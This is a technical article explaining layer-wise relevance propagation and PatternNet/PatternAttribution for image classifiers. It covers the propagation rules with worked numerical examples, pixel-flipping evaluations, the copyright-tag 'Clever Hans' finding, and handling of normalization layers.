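# Layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern-based explanations on large image networks: what they show and where they fail

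## How do propagation methods explain an image classifier?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining single decisions of a trained neural network. For a network that classifies photographs, LRP starts from the network's score for one category, such as "rooster", and passes this score backwards through the network until every pixel has a share of it, called the pixel's relevance. An image of these relevance values is a relevance map, which many papers call a heatmap or an attribution map. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP with hand-designed rules. The related methods PatternNet and PatternAttribution, from *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), also work backwards through the layers but use directions learned from data.

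### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier of this kind is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This cut-off at zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Write $a_i$ for the output (the activation) of neuron $i$ in one layer and $w_{ij}$ for the weight that connects it to neuron $j$ in the next. Then

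$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j).$$

The number $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and LRP depends almost entirely on how it treats these contributions. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer below, and the layer uses the same weights at every position in the image. Pooling layers in between shrink the grid by keeping the largest value in each small window (max-pooling) or the mean (average pooling). The last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its outputs are the class scores, or logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to 1.

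Propagation methods explain a network after training, when its weights are fixed. The function it computes is far too large to understand by inspecting those weights. VGG-16, a standard network in this literature, has 138 million weights and needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 × 224 pixels, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They follow the usual practice of starting LRP from the logit of the class in question, before softmax. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Not Just a Black Box* that a neuron which raises all logits by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities. Such a neuron still adds to each logit, so a map of one logit can give relevance to pixels that do nothing to separate that class from the others.

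Bach and colleagues wanted pixel scores $R_d$ that add up, at least approximately, to the classifier's output $f(x)$. A positive score marks evidence for the class, and a negative score marks evidence against it. For a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the obvious choice is $R_i = w_i x_i$, which leaves the bias $b$ unassigned.

Unlike LRP, the gradient measures how fast the score changes with each pixel. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a picture of a car. Squared gradients show what would make the image more or less a car, but not what makes it a car. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with a photograph of a scooter. Squared gradients highlight the empty street around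 the scooter, because painting scooter-like shapes there would raise the score, while the LRP map highlights the scooter itself.

### The backward step

Suppose the relevance $R_j$ of every neuron in some layer is already known. At the top this is trivial, since the chosen class has its logit as relevance and all other classes have zero. LRP splits each $R_j$ into messages $R_{i \leftarrow j}$, one for every neuron $i$ that fed neuron $j$, under two conditions:

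$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

By the first condition a neuron hands down exactly what it received. By the second, a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it from above. Adding up the second equation over all $i$ and exchanging the order of the sums gives $\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j$, so the total is the same in both layers. Repeated down to the pixels, this yields

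$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p .$$

This property is called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to current in an electrical circuit, where what flows into a node flows out again. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) expresses it in matrix form, with each column of the matrix of shares adding up to 1. A colour image has three values per pixel, and the pixel's relevance is the sum of their relevances.

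Conservation is a weak constraint. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints and stated that many algorithms could satisfy them. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so no input can count against the decision. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) describes a map that spreads the score evenly over the whole image and another that puts all of it on the first pixel. Both conserve relevance perfectly for every image.

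### The rules

A rule is a formula for the messages. The differences between rules can be seen in one neuron with inputs 3 and 2, weights 1 and −1, zero bias, and a relevance of 1. Its inputs contribute 3 and −2, so its output is 1.

The simplest formula, the z-rule, divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

The two inputs receive 3 and −2. The first input receives three times the relevance being divided, because the two contributions partly cancel and the rule divides by their small sum. Closer cancellation makes the shares larger in magnitude. With a second input of 2.9, the output falls to 0.1, and a relevance of 1 would split into 30 and −29. Bach and colleagues named this unboundedness as the rule's drawback. They also noted that a nonzero bias takes a share $b_j/z_j$ of the relevance, so the total is only approximately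 conserved at the pixels in most real networks.

Their first remedy was the ε-rule, which adds a small stabilizer to the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

The stabilizer absorbs some relevance, and it absorbs the most at neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. Users of the rule accept this loss because the noise comes from those neurons.

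The αβ-rule avoids the cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately. With $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the positive and negative parts,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Later papers flipped the sign of β, and a setting such as α2β1 refers to the later form. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 drops the negative contributions altogether and leaves the z+ rule, which for nonnegative activations reads

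$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j .$$

Montavon and colleagues observe that Excitation Backprop, developed independently, uses the same formula as the z+ rule. The rule also follows from Deep Taylor decomposition, which expands each neuron's relevance around a nearby point where that relevance is zero.

The γ-rule lies between the two extremes. It keeps the negative contributions but inflates the positive weights:

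$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j .$$

At γ = 0 this is the z-rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z+ rule. Any bias is one more term in the denominator's sum.

Pixels need a rule of their own. Hidden activations after a ReLU are never negative, but pixel values often are, because the usual preprocessing subtracts an average colour. They do have known limits, a lowest value $l_i \le 0$ and a highest value $h_i \ge 0$, and the rule for bounded pixels in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* uses them:

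$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-, \qquad R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

Neither term of $q_{ij}$ can be negative. A pixel gains relevance for lying above its minimum if its weight is positive, or below its maximum if its weight is negative. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) places the rule under a z+ map so that positive relevance from above cannot become negative at the pixels.

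The table below shows the result of applying each formula to the same neuron. The last row treats the two inputs as pixels with values between 0 and 4.

| Rule | Division | Relevance of the inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 3/1 and −2/1 | (3, −2) | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.25 | 3/1.25 and −2/1.25 | (2.4, −1.6) | 0.8 |
| αβ-rule, α2β1 | 2 × 3/3 and −1 × 2/2 | (2, −1) | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 6/4 and −2/4 | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
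| z+ rule | 3/3 and 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Bounded-pixel rule | 3/5 and 2/5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 1 |

Every rule in the table except the ε-rule conserves relevance exactly, so conservation can't be used to choose among the others. Raising the second input lowers the output, but depending on the rule, that input receives negative, zero or positive relevance. In a deep network, a rule must be chosen for every layer, so practitioners often use a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers.

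These methods require little computation. Montavon and colleagues reduce the z+ rule to four operations per layer: run the activations forward through the positive weights, divide the relevance by the result, run the quotient backward through the same weights, and multiply by the activations. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) timed LRP on VGG-16 at 204 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, and 2.4 for a method that covers the image patch by patch and measures the drop in the score.

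### Why the z-rule is gradient times input

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, and Shrikumar and colleagues both proved that, in networks with linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the z-rule gives each pixel its value multiplied by the gradient of the score at that pixel. In many networks, the z-rule's map can therefore be computed without relevance propagation.

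The proof is a cancellation. Start at an output neuron $k$ with relevance equal to its own value, $R_k = a_k$. One layer down, the z-rule gives

$$R_j = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\, a_k = a_j w_{jk} .$$

In the next layer down, each active neuron $j$ has $z_j = a_j$, and the activation cancels again:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\, a_j w_{jk} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} w_{jk} .$$

The remaining sum over the active neurons is the derivative of $a_k$ with respect to $a_i$. A neuron switched off by its ReLU has zero activation, so it receives no relevance, and no gradient passes through it. Max-pooling sends all relevance to the largest input, which also receives all the gradient. Repeating the same step down to the pixels gives $R_i = x_i \,\partial f / \partial x_i$. For the neuron in the table, the gradient (1, −1) times the input (3, 2) is indeed (3, −2). The proof requires the denominators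 to include the biases, as inputs with the constant value 1, and ε to be zero or vanishingly small.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the relevance from the ε-rule equals the input times a modified gradient, whatever the activation function. The modified gradient replaces the derivative $g'(z)$ of each activation function $g$ with the ratio $g(z)/z$. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. A sigmoid has the value 0.5 at zero, so the ratio grows without bound as $z$ approaches zero, and in their experiments the relevance was then concentrated on a few features.

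The equivalence is a problem for the z-rule on deep networks, because gradients there are noisy. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and tracked the "barbell" score. The gradient fluctuated much faster than the score. An explanation can therefore describe the function exactly at one image and still show almost nothing about what the network responded to. The z+, αβ- and γ-rules break the equivalence by weighting positive contributions differently from negative ones, and Samek and colleagues show that the γ-rule's result resembles a smoothed gradient with a bias towards positive values. The maps are less noisy, but they no longer follow from the function alone, so the choice of rule needs its own justification.

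### What the larger networks add

The formulas above fit VGG with almost no adjustment. VGG-16 and VGG-19 consist of small convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, with three fully connected layers at the top, in which each neuron takes input from the entire layer below. The later architectures are deeper and contain parts that the rules were not written for.

GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, runs filters of several sizes in parallel and joins their outputs. ResNet, which commonly has 50 to 152 layers, uses skip connections to carry the activations around each block of layers and add them to the block's output. DenseNet also uses skip connections but joins the earlier activations to the later ones as extra channels instead of adding them. EfficientNet has gates, small side networks that compute a number between 0 and 1 for each channel and multiply the channel by it. It also replaces the ReLU with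 a smooth function, $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, so by the result of Ancona and colleagues, the z-rule and gradient times input give different results there.

ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet also rely on batch normalization. After training, a batch normalization layer subtracts a fixed mean from each channel, divides by a fixed standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result by learned constants. These operations are linear, so an engineer can fold them into the weights and bias of a neighbouring convolution without changing the network's output. Samek, Arras and colleagues describe this as the typical treatment before LRP. It is an example of canonization, which rewrites a network as an equivalent one without the layers that interfere with a propagation rule.

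Rewriting helps less with a skip connection. The sum of the two paths is equivalent to a neuron with two inputs and weights of 1. If the paths carry opposite signs, the z-rule has the same cancellation problem as in the worked example. A gate multiplies two activations, and no rule in the table covers products.

### How researchers score a map

Researchers evaluate relevance maps indirectly because there are no correct maps to compare them with. Samek and colleagues remark in the review that an expert could produce a correct map only by already understanding how the network decides.

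The most common is pixel-flipping, which targets faithfulness, or how well a map matches the features that in fact change the network's output. The experimenter removes pixels or small regions in order of relevance, highest first, and records the class score after each removal. If the map is faithful, the score should fall fast. Writing $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ removals, the area over the perturbation curve is

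$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right),$$

averaged over many images, and higher is better. The deletion score is the area under the same kind of curve, usually drawn for the class probability, so there lower is better. The insertion score reverses the procedure. It starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the most relevant pixels first, and rewards a large area under the rising curve.

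All of these measures depend on how a pixel is "removed". Grey or black patches are unusual inputs for a network trained on intact photographs, and the score may drop for that reason alone. In the review, Samek and colleagues filled the gaps by inpainting but still had a problem with integrated gradients. After they removed 10% of the pixels from a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, the score had mostly collapsed, although the dog looked almost unchanged. The procedure had in effect created an adversarial example, an image altered to fool the network. A steep early drop can therefore mean that a map has found the network's weaknesses rather than the pattern it normally uses.

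In the same test, LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. Samek and colleagues attribute this to ResNet's strided convolutions, which skip positions, whereas VGG uses pooling layers. That may be right, but the networks also differ in depth, batch normalization and skip connections, and a comparison of two models can't separate these causes.

A second group of measures checks whether relevance falls on the object. One is the share of positive relevance inside a mask or bounding box around the object. The pointing game is cruder and checks only whether the single most relevant pixel lies on the object, often with a few pixels' tolerance. Both measures assume that the network used the object. In their 2016 paper, Samek and colleagues instead used the ratio of relevance outside the box to relevance inside it to measure how much a network relies on context. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs,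 context seemed unimportant for airplanes and sheep and considerably more important for chairs and sofas. A low share inside the box can therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that the classifier relies on context, and the share alone is not enough to tell which.

Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how alike two maps are. It slides a small window over both, compares their brightness and contrast, measures how well their patterns correlate, and averages the results into a score that is 1 for identical images. Researchers use it to compare maps of the same photograph for two different classes, where a score near 1 suggests that the maps barely depend on the class. They also use it to compare maps made before and after replacing trained weights with random ones. Dropping the signs of the relevance or rescaling each map to a common range before the comparison can give two quite different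 maps a high score.

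## What did relevance maps show when first applied to ImageNet-scale networks?

In 2015, Bach and colleagues produced the first LRP maps of a large network, using a handful of photographs from Wikimedia Commons. They used a pretrained network from the open-source package Caffe. The network, usually called CaffeNet, has eight layers of weights and was trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition (ILSVRC), then the standard test for image classifiers. For a rooster, relevance fell on the comb and some of the feathers, and for an espresso, it fell on the rim and handle of the cup. For a tabby cat, relevance also fell on the road under the cat, apparently because the road's colour and texture resemble fur.

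Bach and colleagues showed a table lamp in front of boldly patterned wallpaper, which received little relevance despite its many strong edges. This rules out the simplest objection, that the maps merely trace edges, though only for a few photographs. They also printed two failures, both pictures of toilet paper, and blamed the classifier, which had given the right category a low score. They may have been right, but maps can't test the method if good ones are taken as support for it and bad ones are always blamed on the network.

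Their only numerical test used handwritten digits, where flipping a pixel has an obvious meaning because nearly every pixel is black or white. A pixel in a photograph has no such opposite. They left the evaluation of maps as an open problem.

### Removing regions from photographs

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted pixel-flipping to colour photographs. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. CaffeNet classified the ILSVRC2012 images, and a network trained on MIT Places classified the rest.

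For each image, they computed a relevance map for the network's predicted category and ranked the image's regions by relevance. Each region was a square of 9 × 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image. They filled the regions with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They then compared the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) with its value when regions were replaced in random order.

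The test compared three kinds of map. Gradient sensitivity scores a pixel by the size of the gradient across its three colour values. Deconvolution, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, sends a signal backwards through the network's filters and sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. It uses the image only to route the signal through the max-pooling layers. Samek and colleagues found that deconvolution maps did not adapt to the individual image at all in a digit network without pooling. The test used LRP with the ε-rule, at ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, and with the αβ-rule at α2β1. Bach and colleagues had used these settings, which were not tuned for the test.

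LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with the ε-rule slightly ahead of the αβ-rule. Deconvolution came second and gradient sensitivity last. On SUN397, gradient sensitivity did worse than removing regions at random. Samek and colleagues suggested that the network's gradients were unreliable there because it was trained on MIT Places, not SUN397. On MIT Places, the same network's sensitivity maps initially did better than random. All methods did less well relative to random order on the scene collections, where evidence for the category is spread over most of the picture.

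They also compared file sizes, arguing that a good map is sparse and so compresses well. As JPEG files, LRP maps took 13 to 14 kilobytes, deconvolution maps 18 to 20 and sensitivity maps 22 to 25. This is weak evidence, since a blank map would compress best.

The region-removal result is much stronger, and for years it was the main quantitative argument for LRP on photographs. But it depends on which methods LRP was compared with. Sensitivity ignores both the sign of the gradient and the value of the pixel. The study left out gradient times input, which is closer to LRP and equivalent to the z-rule in simple ReLU networks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of LRP's lead came from its propagation rules and how much from multiplying by the input.

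The region-removal test also did not require a map to depend on the class. Every map explained the predicted category, and every curve followed that category's score. A method that highlighted the most prominent object in a photograph, regardless of the category being explained, would do well because removing that object would lower the predicted score quickly. Detecting this flaw requires comparing maps for two categories in the same image. Bach and colleagues had done so for digits, where the open left side of a 3 counts against reading it as an 8, but the region-removal study did not do it for photographs.

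### Comparing networks by eye

Relevance maps for GoogLeNet, a much deeper network than CaffeNet, soon followed. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* presents maps of eight photographs for both networks, made with the z+ rule in every layer but the first. Relevance covers a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above a match and two frogs. Much of it falls on the background in a picture of sheep against a background of their own colour and in one of a scooter in a busy street. The maps of the two networks look alike, and the paper presents this as a sign that the method works regardless of architecture.

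A year later, Samek and colleagues noted that on many animal pictures, GoogLeNet's relevance was sparser than CaffeNet's and more concentrated on the face. They took this to suggest that GoogLeNet had found a better way to pick out the relevant information. The earlier observation of similarity and this one of difference may both be correct, but without a measure of how similar the maps should be, either counted in favour of the method. The 2016 paper also warned that no single rule suits all models, so a setting of α and β that works for CaffeNet may not work for GoogLeNet.

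### The copyright tag

LRP's best-known early success was on a classifier that was not a deep network. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a fine-tuned CaffeNet with an older design, the Fisher vector classifier. This classifier describes thousands of small image patches by their edge directions, summarizes how these descriptions deviate from typical patches, and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. To explain the resulting score, they divided it among the entries of the summary, passed each share back to the patches with the ε-rule, and spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. The maps are coarse, but removing the highest-ranked regions lowered the score faster than removing regions at random.

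Both classifiers sorted the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs into 20 categories and were scored by average precision, which is 100% if every picture containing the category ranks above every picture without it. Across all categories, the deep network scored 72.12% and the other classifier 59.99%. On horses, they scored 81.60% and 80.45%. Judging by these figures alone, both had learned to recognize horses about equally well.

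In one horse picture, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom-left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. The average map over many horse pictures had a bright spot in the same corner. When Bach and colleagues erased the tag, the Fisher vector map changed completely, while the deep network's map hardly changed.

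Four years later, much of the same group, with Bach now publishing as Lapuschkin, returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) and found such tags in about a fifth of the horse images. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, though the benchmark had been in wide use for years. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In their example, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse after they removed the tag, and it detected a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow.

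This is good evidence, and better than a high AOPC, because the map led to a specific prediction that an experiment could refute. The map showed where to look, but the edits to the images prove that the network uses the shortcut, and would do so even if the map had been wrong about everything else in the picture.

*Analyzing Classifiers* concluded more broadly that deep networks classify images by the object itself and ignore its surroundings. Results for other categories seemed to support this. For boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water and the deep network on the boat. For sheep, where the deep network scored 74.04% and the Fisher vector classifier 49.58%, the Fisher vector classifier responded to the texture of the wool and the deep network to the animal's outline. But the two models differed in more than depth. The deep network was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned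 on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, whereas the Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the 2007 edition. Any of these differences could explain why one of them learned to use the tag.

The deep network had also learned a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the relevance maps automatically by similarity instead of inspecting them one by one, a procedure they called spectral relevance analysis. In one small group of aeroplane pictures, the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders. The network needs square inputs, so the engineers had padded oblong photographs by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced smooth strips of blue sky, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the strips with random noise sharply lowered the aeroplane score, while using plain sky-blue strips on pictures without aeroplanes raised it.

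The same researchers had earlier looked through maps for all 20 categories and missed this. The maps contained the information, but a person looking at a few examples tends to see the expected object and stop looking. The network didn't depend mainly on the strips, but the finding contradicts the claim that it ignored everything except the object.

### A layer the rules did not fit

CaffeNet and GoogLeNet contain a type of layer that the original rules could not handle. Local renormalization divides each neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of the neurons around it:

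$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2\right)^c}.$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are fixed positive constants, and the sum includes $x_k$ itself. The standard backward step divides a sum of contributions $z_{ij}$, but in this formula the neighbours only change the factor that multiplies $x_k$, and there is no obvious way to divide a product into shares.

The simplest option is to treat the normalization layer as if it passed its input on unchanged. All the relevance of $y_k$ then goes to $x_k$, and the neighbours that suppressed it get none. The Deep Taylor maps of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet were computed this way.

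Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, used a Taylor expansion instead, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a sum with one term per input. One candidate for the point is the input with every neighbour set to zero, so that only $x_k$ is active. This fails, because the derivative with respect to a neighbour $x_j$ contains the product $x_k x_j$, which is zero there, and the neighbours again receive nothing. Binder and colleagues therefore took the derivatives at the actual input and used them to estimate the difference between the two points:

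$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} \; - \; 2bc \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b \sum_{i} x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}.$$

The first term is the output that $x_k$ would produce alone, and each term of the sum is the suppression due to one neighbour. Relevance is divided in proportion to these terms. For $b = c = 1$, $x_k = 2$ and a single neighbour with activation 1, the terms are 0.4 and −0.11, so a relevance of 1 splits into about 1.38 for $x_k$ and −0.38 for the neighbour. The terms sum to 0.29, while the true output is 0.33, so the expansion is approximate even in this small case.

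Binder and colleagues tested the Taylor rule by pixel-flipping with random colours and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten categories, the Taylor rule lowered the area from 37.10 to 35.47 when the other layers used the ε-rule with ε = 0.01, and from 56.13 to 53.82 when they used α2β1. On 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places, the benefit depended on which rule the other layers used. The table gives the change in area when the Taylor rule replaced the simple bypass, so negative numbers are improvements.

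| Rule in the other layers | ImageNet | MIT Places |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | −35.84 | −33.13 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.01 | −26.84 | −24.59 |
| ε-rule, ε = 100 | +8.47 | +5.34 |
| αβ-rule, α2β1 | +0.29 | −0.39 |
| z+ rule | +1.98 | −1.06 |

Binder and colleagues concluded that their extension clearly outperforms the original method, but their results show this only for the ε-rule with a small or moderate stabilizer ε, which also gave the best scores overall. With the other settings, the extension made little difference or made results slightly worse. They suggest that a large ε smooths away small contributions.

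The choice of rule for the ordinary layers could matter more than whether the Taylor expansion was used. On ImageNet, the z+ rule scored about 50 points worse than α2β1 with or without the expansion, and it came last on both large collections. Yet the z+ rule had produced the convincing-looking Deep Taylor maps of frogs and sharks. Either visual inspection or the pixel-removal test is a poor way to judge these maps, and in 2016 nobody knew which.

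A score for the finished map also doesn't show which layers shaped it. The closest check was in the region-removal study, where Samek and colleagues followed a CIFAR-10 network through training and found that AOPC rose along with accuracy. AOPC depends on the network both for the map and for the score that falls when pixels are removed, so the rise could reflect better maps, or the better-trained network may just have started with a higher score that could fall further. None of these early studies scrambled the weights of one layer and checked whether the map for the same image changed. The normalization problem also returned in a new form with batch normalization, which some researchers were still bypassing when *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposed a rule for it.

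## Do learned signal patterns explain a deep network better?

LRP's rules take the trained weights as given and differ in how they combine them with the activations. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and a team from TU Berlin and Google Brain argued that the weights are not enough, because even in a linear model they do not show which part of the input carries the information. They proposed learning that part from data. The argument comes from neuroimaging, where Stefan Haufe and colleagues had warned in 2014 that a linear model fitted to brain recordings can have large weights in places with no signal.

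### Filters and patterns

Suppose a linear model has to recover a number $y$ from two inputs:

$$x = y\,(1, 0) + \varepsilon\,(1, 1).$$

The first term is the signal, the part of the input that carries $y$. The second is the distractor, which has random strength $\varepsilon$ and contains no information about $y$. The first input is therefore $y + \varepsilon$ and the second is $\varepsilon$, so the model can recover $y$ by subtracting the second input from the first, using weights (1, −1). Kindermans's team call this weight vector the filter and the signal's direction, (1, 0), the pattern.

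The distractor alone determines the filter's direction here. The filter must give zero on (1, 1), so it must be a multiple of (1, −1). A signal along (2, 1) would lead to exactly the same filter as one along (1, 0). Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the weights, so the pattern has to come from data.

With $y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the input is (3, 2), as in the comparison of LRP rules above. The z-rule gives (3, −2), with the distractor contributing 2 to the first number and −2 to the second. These contributions cancel when the model adds them up, but both remain visible in a map because it shows each input separately. Kindermans's team trace the noise in z-rule maps to such distractor contributions.

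Keeping only the positive contributions gives (1, 0), which matches the pattern, but only because of the distractor's sign. With $\varepsilon = -2$, the input is (−1, −2), the output is still 1, and the contributions are −1 and 2. The z+ rule then assigns all the relevance to the second input, which contains only distractor.

| Method | Relevance for input (3, 2) | Relevance for input (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
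| z-rule | (3, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Filter as signal direction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The method in the third row assumes that the signal lies along the filter itself. According to Kindermans's team, deconvolution and Guided Backprop both rely on this assumption. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but also sets negative values to zero during the backward pass.

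This failure requires negative inputs, which occur only at the pixels. In hidden layers, the distractor can still change how the z+ rule splits the output. For example, with a signal along (1, 1, 0), a distractor along (0, 1, 1) and the filter (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), the z+ rule splits an output of 1 into (0.67, 0.33, 0) when there is no distractor. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the output is the same, but the split becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0).

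The explanation (1, 0) in the two-input example is debatable. Setting the second input to zero raises the output from 1 to 3, so the model clearly depends on it, and a map that gives it no relevance hides this. Kindermans's team would reply that such a map has a different purpose. They distinguish the function (the operations that extract $y$, which the gradient describes) from the signal and from the attribution, which measures how much each part of the signal contributes to the output. On this view, the −2 describes the function and does not belong in an attribution. The distinction is reasonable, but it fits poorly with faithfulness tests. These tests change the input and measure the change in output, so they also count inputs that cancel distractors.

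The argument also depends on the distractors being correlated across inputs or stronger in some inputs than in others. No choice of weights can cancel noise that is independent and equally strong in every input. If that were the only disturbance, the smallest filter that recovers $y$ would point along the signal, and the weights could safely be read as the signal's direction. Experiments are needed to tell whether a deep network is closer to this case or to the two-input example.

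### Estimating the pattern

A signal estimate must at least reproduce the output when multiplied by the filter, but this rules out very little. Any direction that is not orthogonal to the filter passes once its length is right. Kindermans's team therefore added a second requirement: after subtracting the estimated signal from the input, the remainder should not covary with $y$. For a linear neuron the signal is $a y$ for some pattern $a$, and the requirement determines $a$:

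$$\mathrm{cov}[x - a y,\; y] = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of $y$. In the two-input example, the first input has covariance $\sigma_y^2$ with $y$ and the second has covariance zero, so $a = (1, 0)$. This assumes that the strength of the distractor is independent of $y$. If the two tended to rise together, part of the distractor would end up in the pattern.

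A ReLU complicates matters, because training has no reason to make the weights cancel distractors for inputs that leave the neuron inactive. The distractor may therefore look different on the two sides of zero. The two-component estimator uses one pattern, $a_+$, for inputs with $y > 0$ and another, $a_-$, for the rest. To derive them, Kindermans's team split the covariance of $x$ and $y$ into a part from the active inputs and a part from the inactive ones, and required the estimated signal to match each part separately. For the active inputs this gives

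$$a_+ = \frac{c}{w^\top c}, \qquad c = \mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y],$$

where $w$ is the filter, $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over active inputs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all inputs. The formula for $a_-$ is analogous. When the relation between input and output is linear throughout, both reduce to the linear estimator.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) writes the formula with $\mathbb{E}_+[y]$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[y]$, which makes $c$ an ordinary covariance over the active inputs. The two versions generally give different patterns. Only the version with $\mathbb{E}_+[y]$ is unaffected by adding a constant to every input, which matters in one of the tests below.

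### Two backward passes

PatternNet runs the usual gradient computation but replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern. The result is an estimate of the signal in the image, in colour, and its values do not add up to the class score. PatternAttribution replaces each weight with the product of weight and pattern:

$$R_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, R_j ,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the entry for input $i$ in the pattern $a_+$ of neuron $j$, and the sum runs over the active neurons. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, implemented both and needed only one change to turn the first into the second, a line that multiplies the patterns by the filters.

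That multiplication matters when an input correlates with a neuron's output but has a weight of zero. The input's entry in the pattern is not zero, so PatternNet can highlight it even though it has no effect on the neuron's output, whereas PatternAttribution assigns it no relevance. The multiplication also makes PatternAttribution a form of LRP. Dividing by $w^\top c$ in the formula for $a_+$ makes each neuron's products $w_{ij} a_{ij}$ add up to 1, so the neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received.

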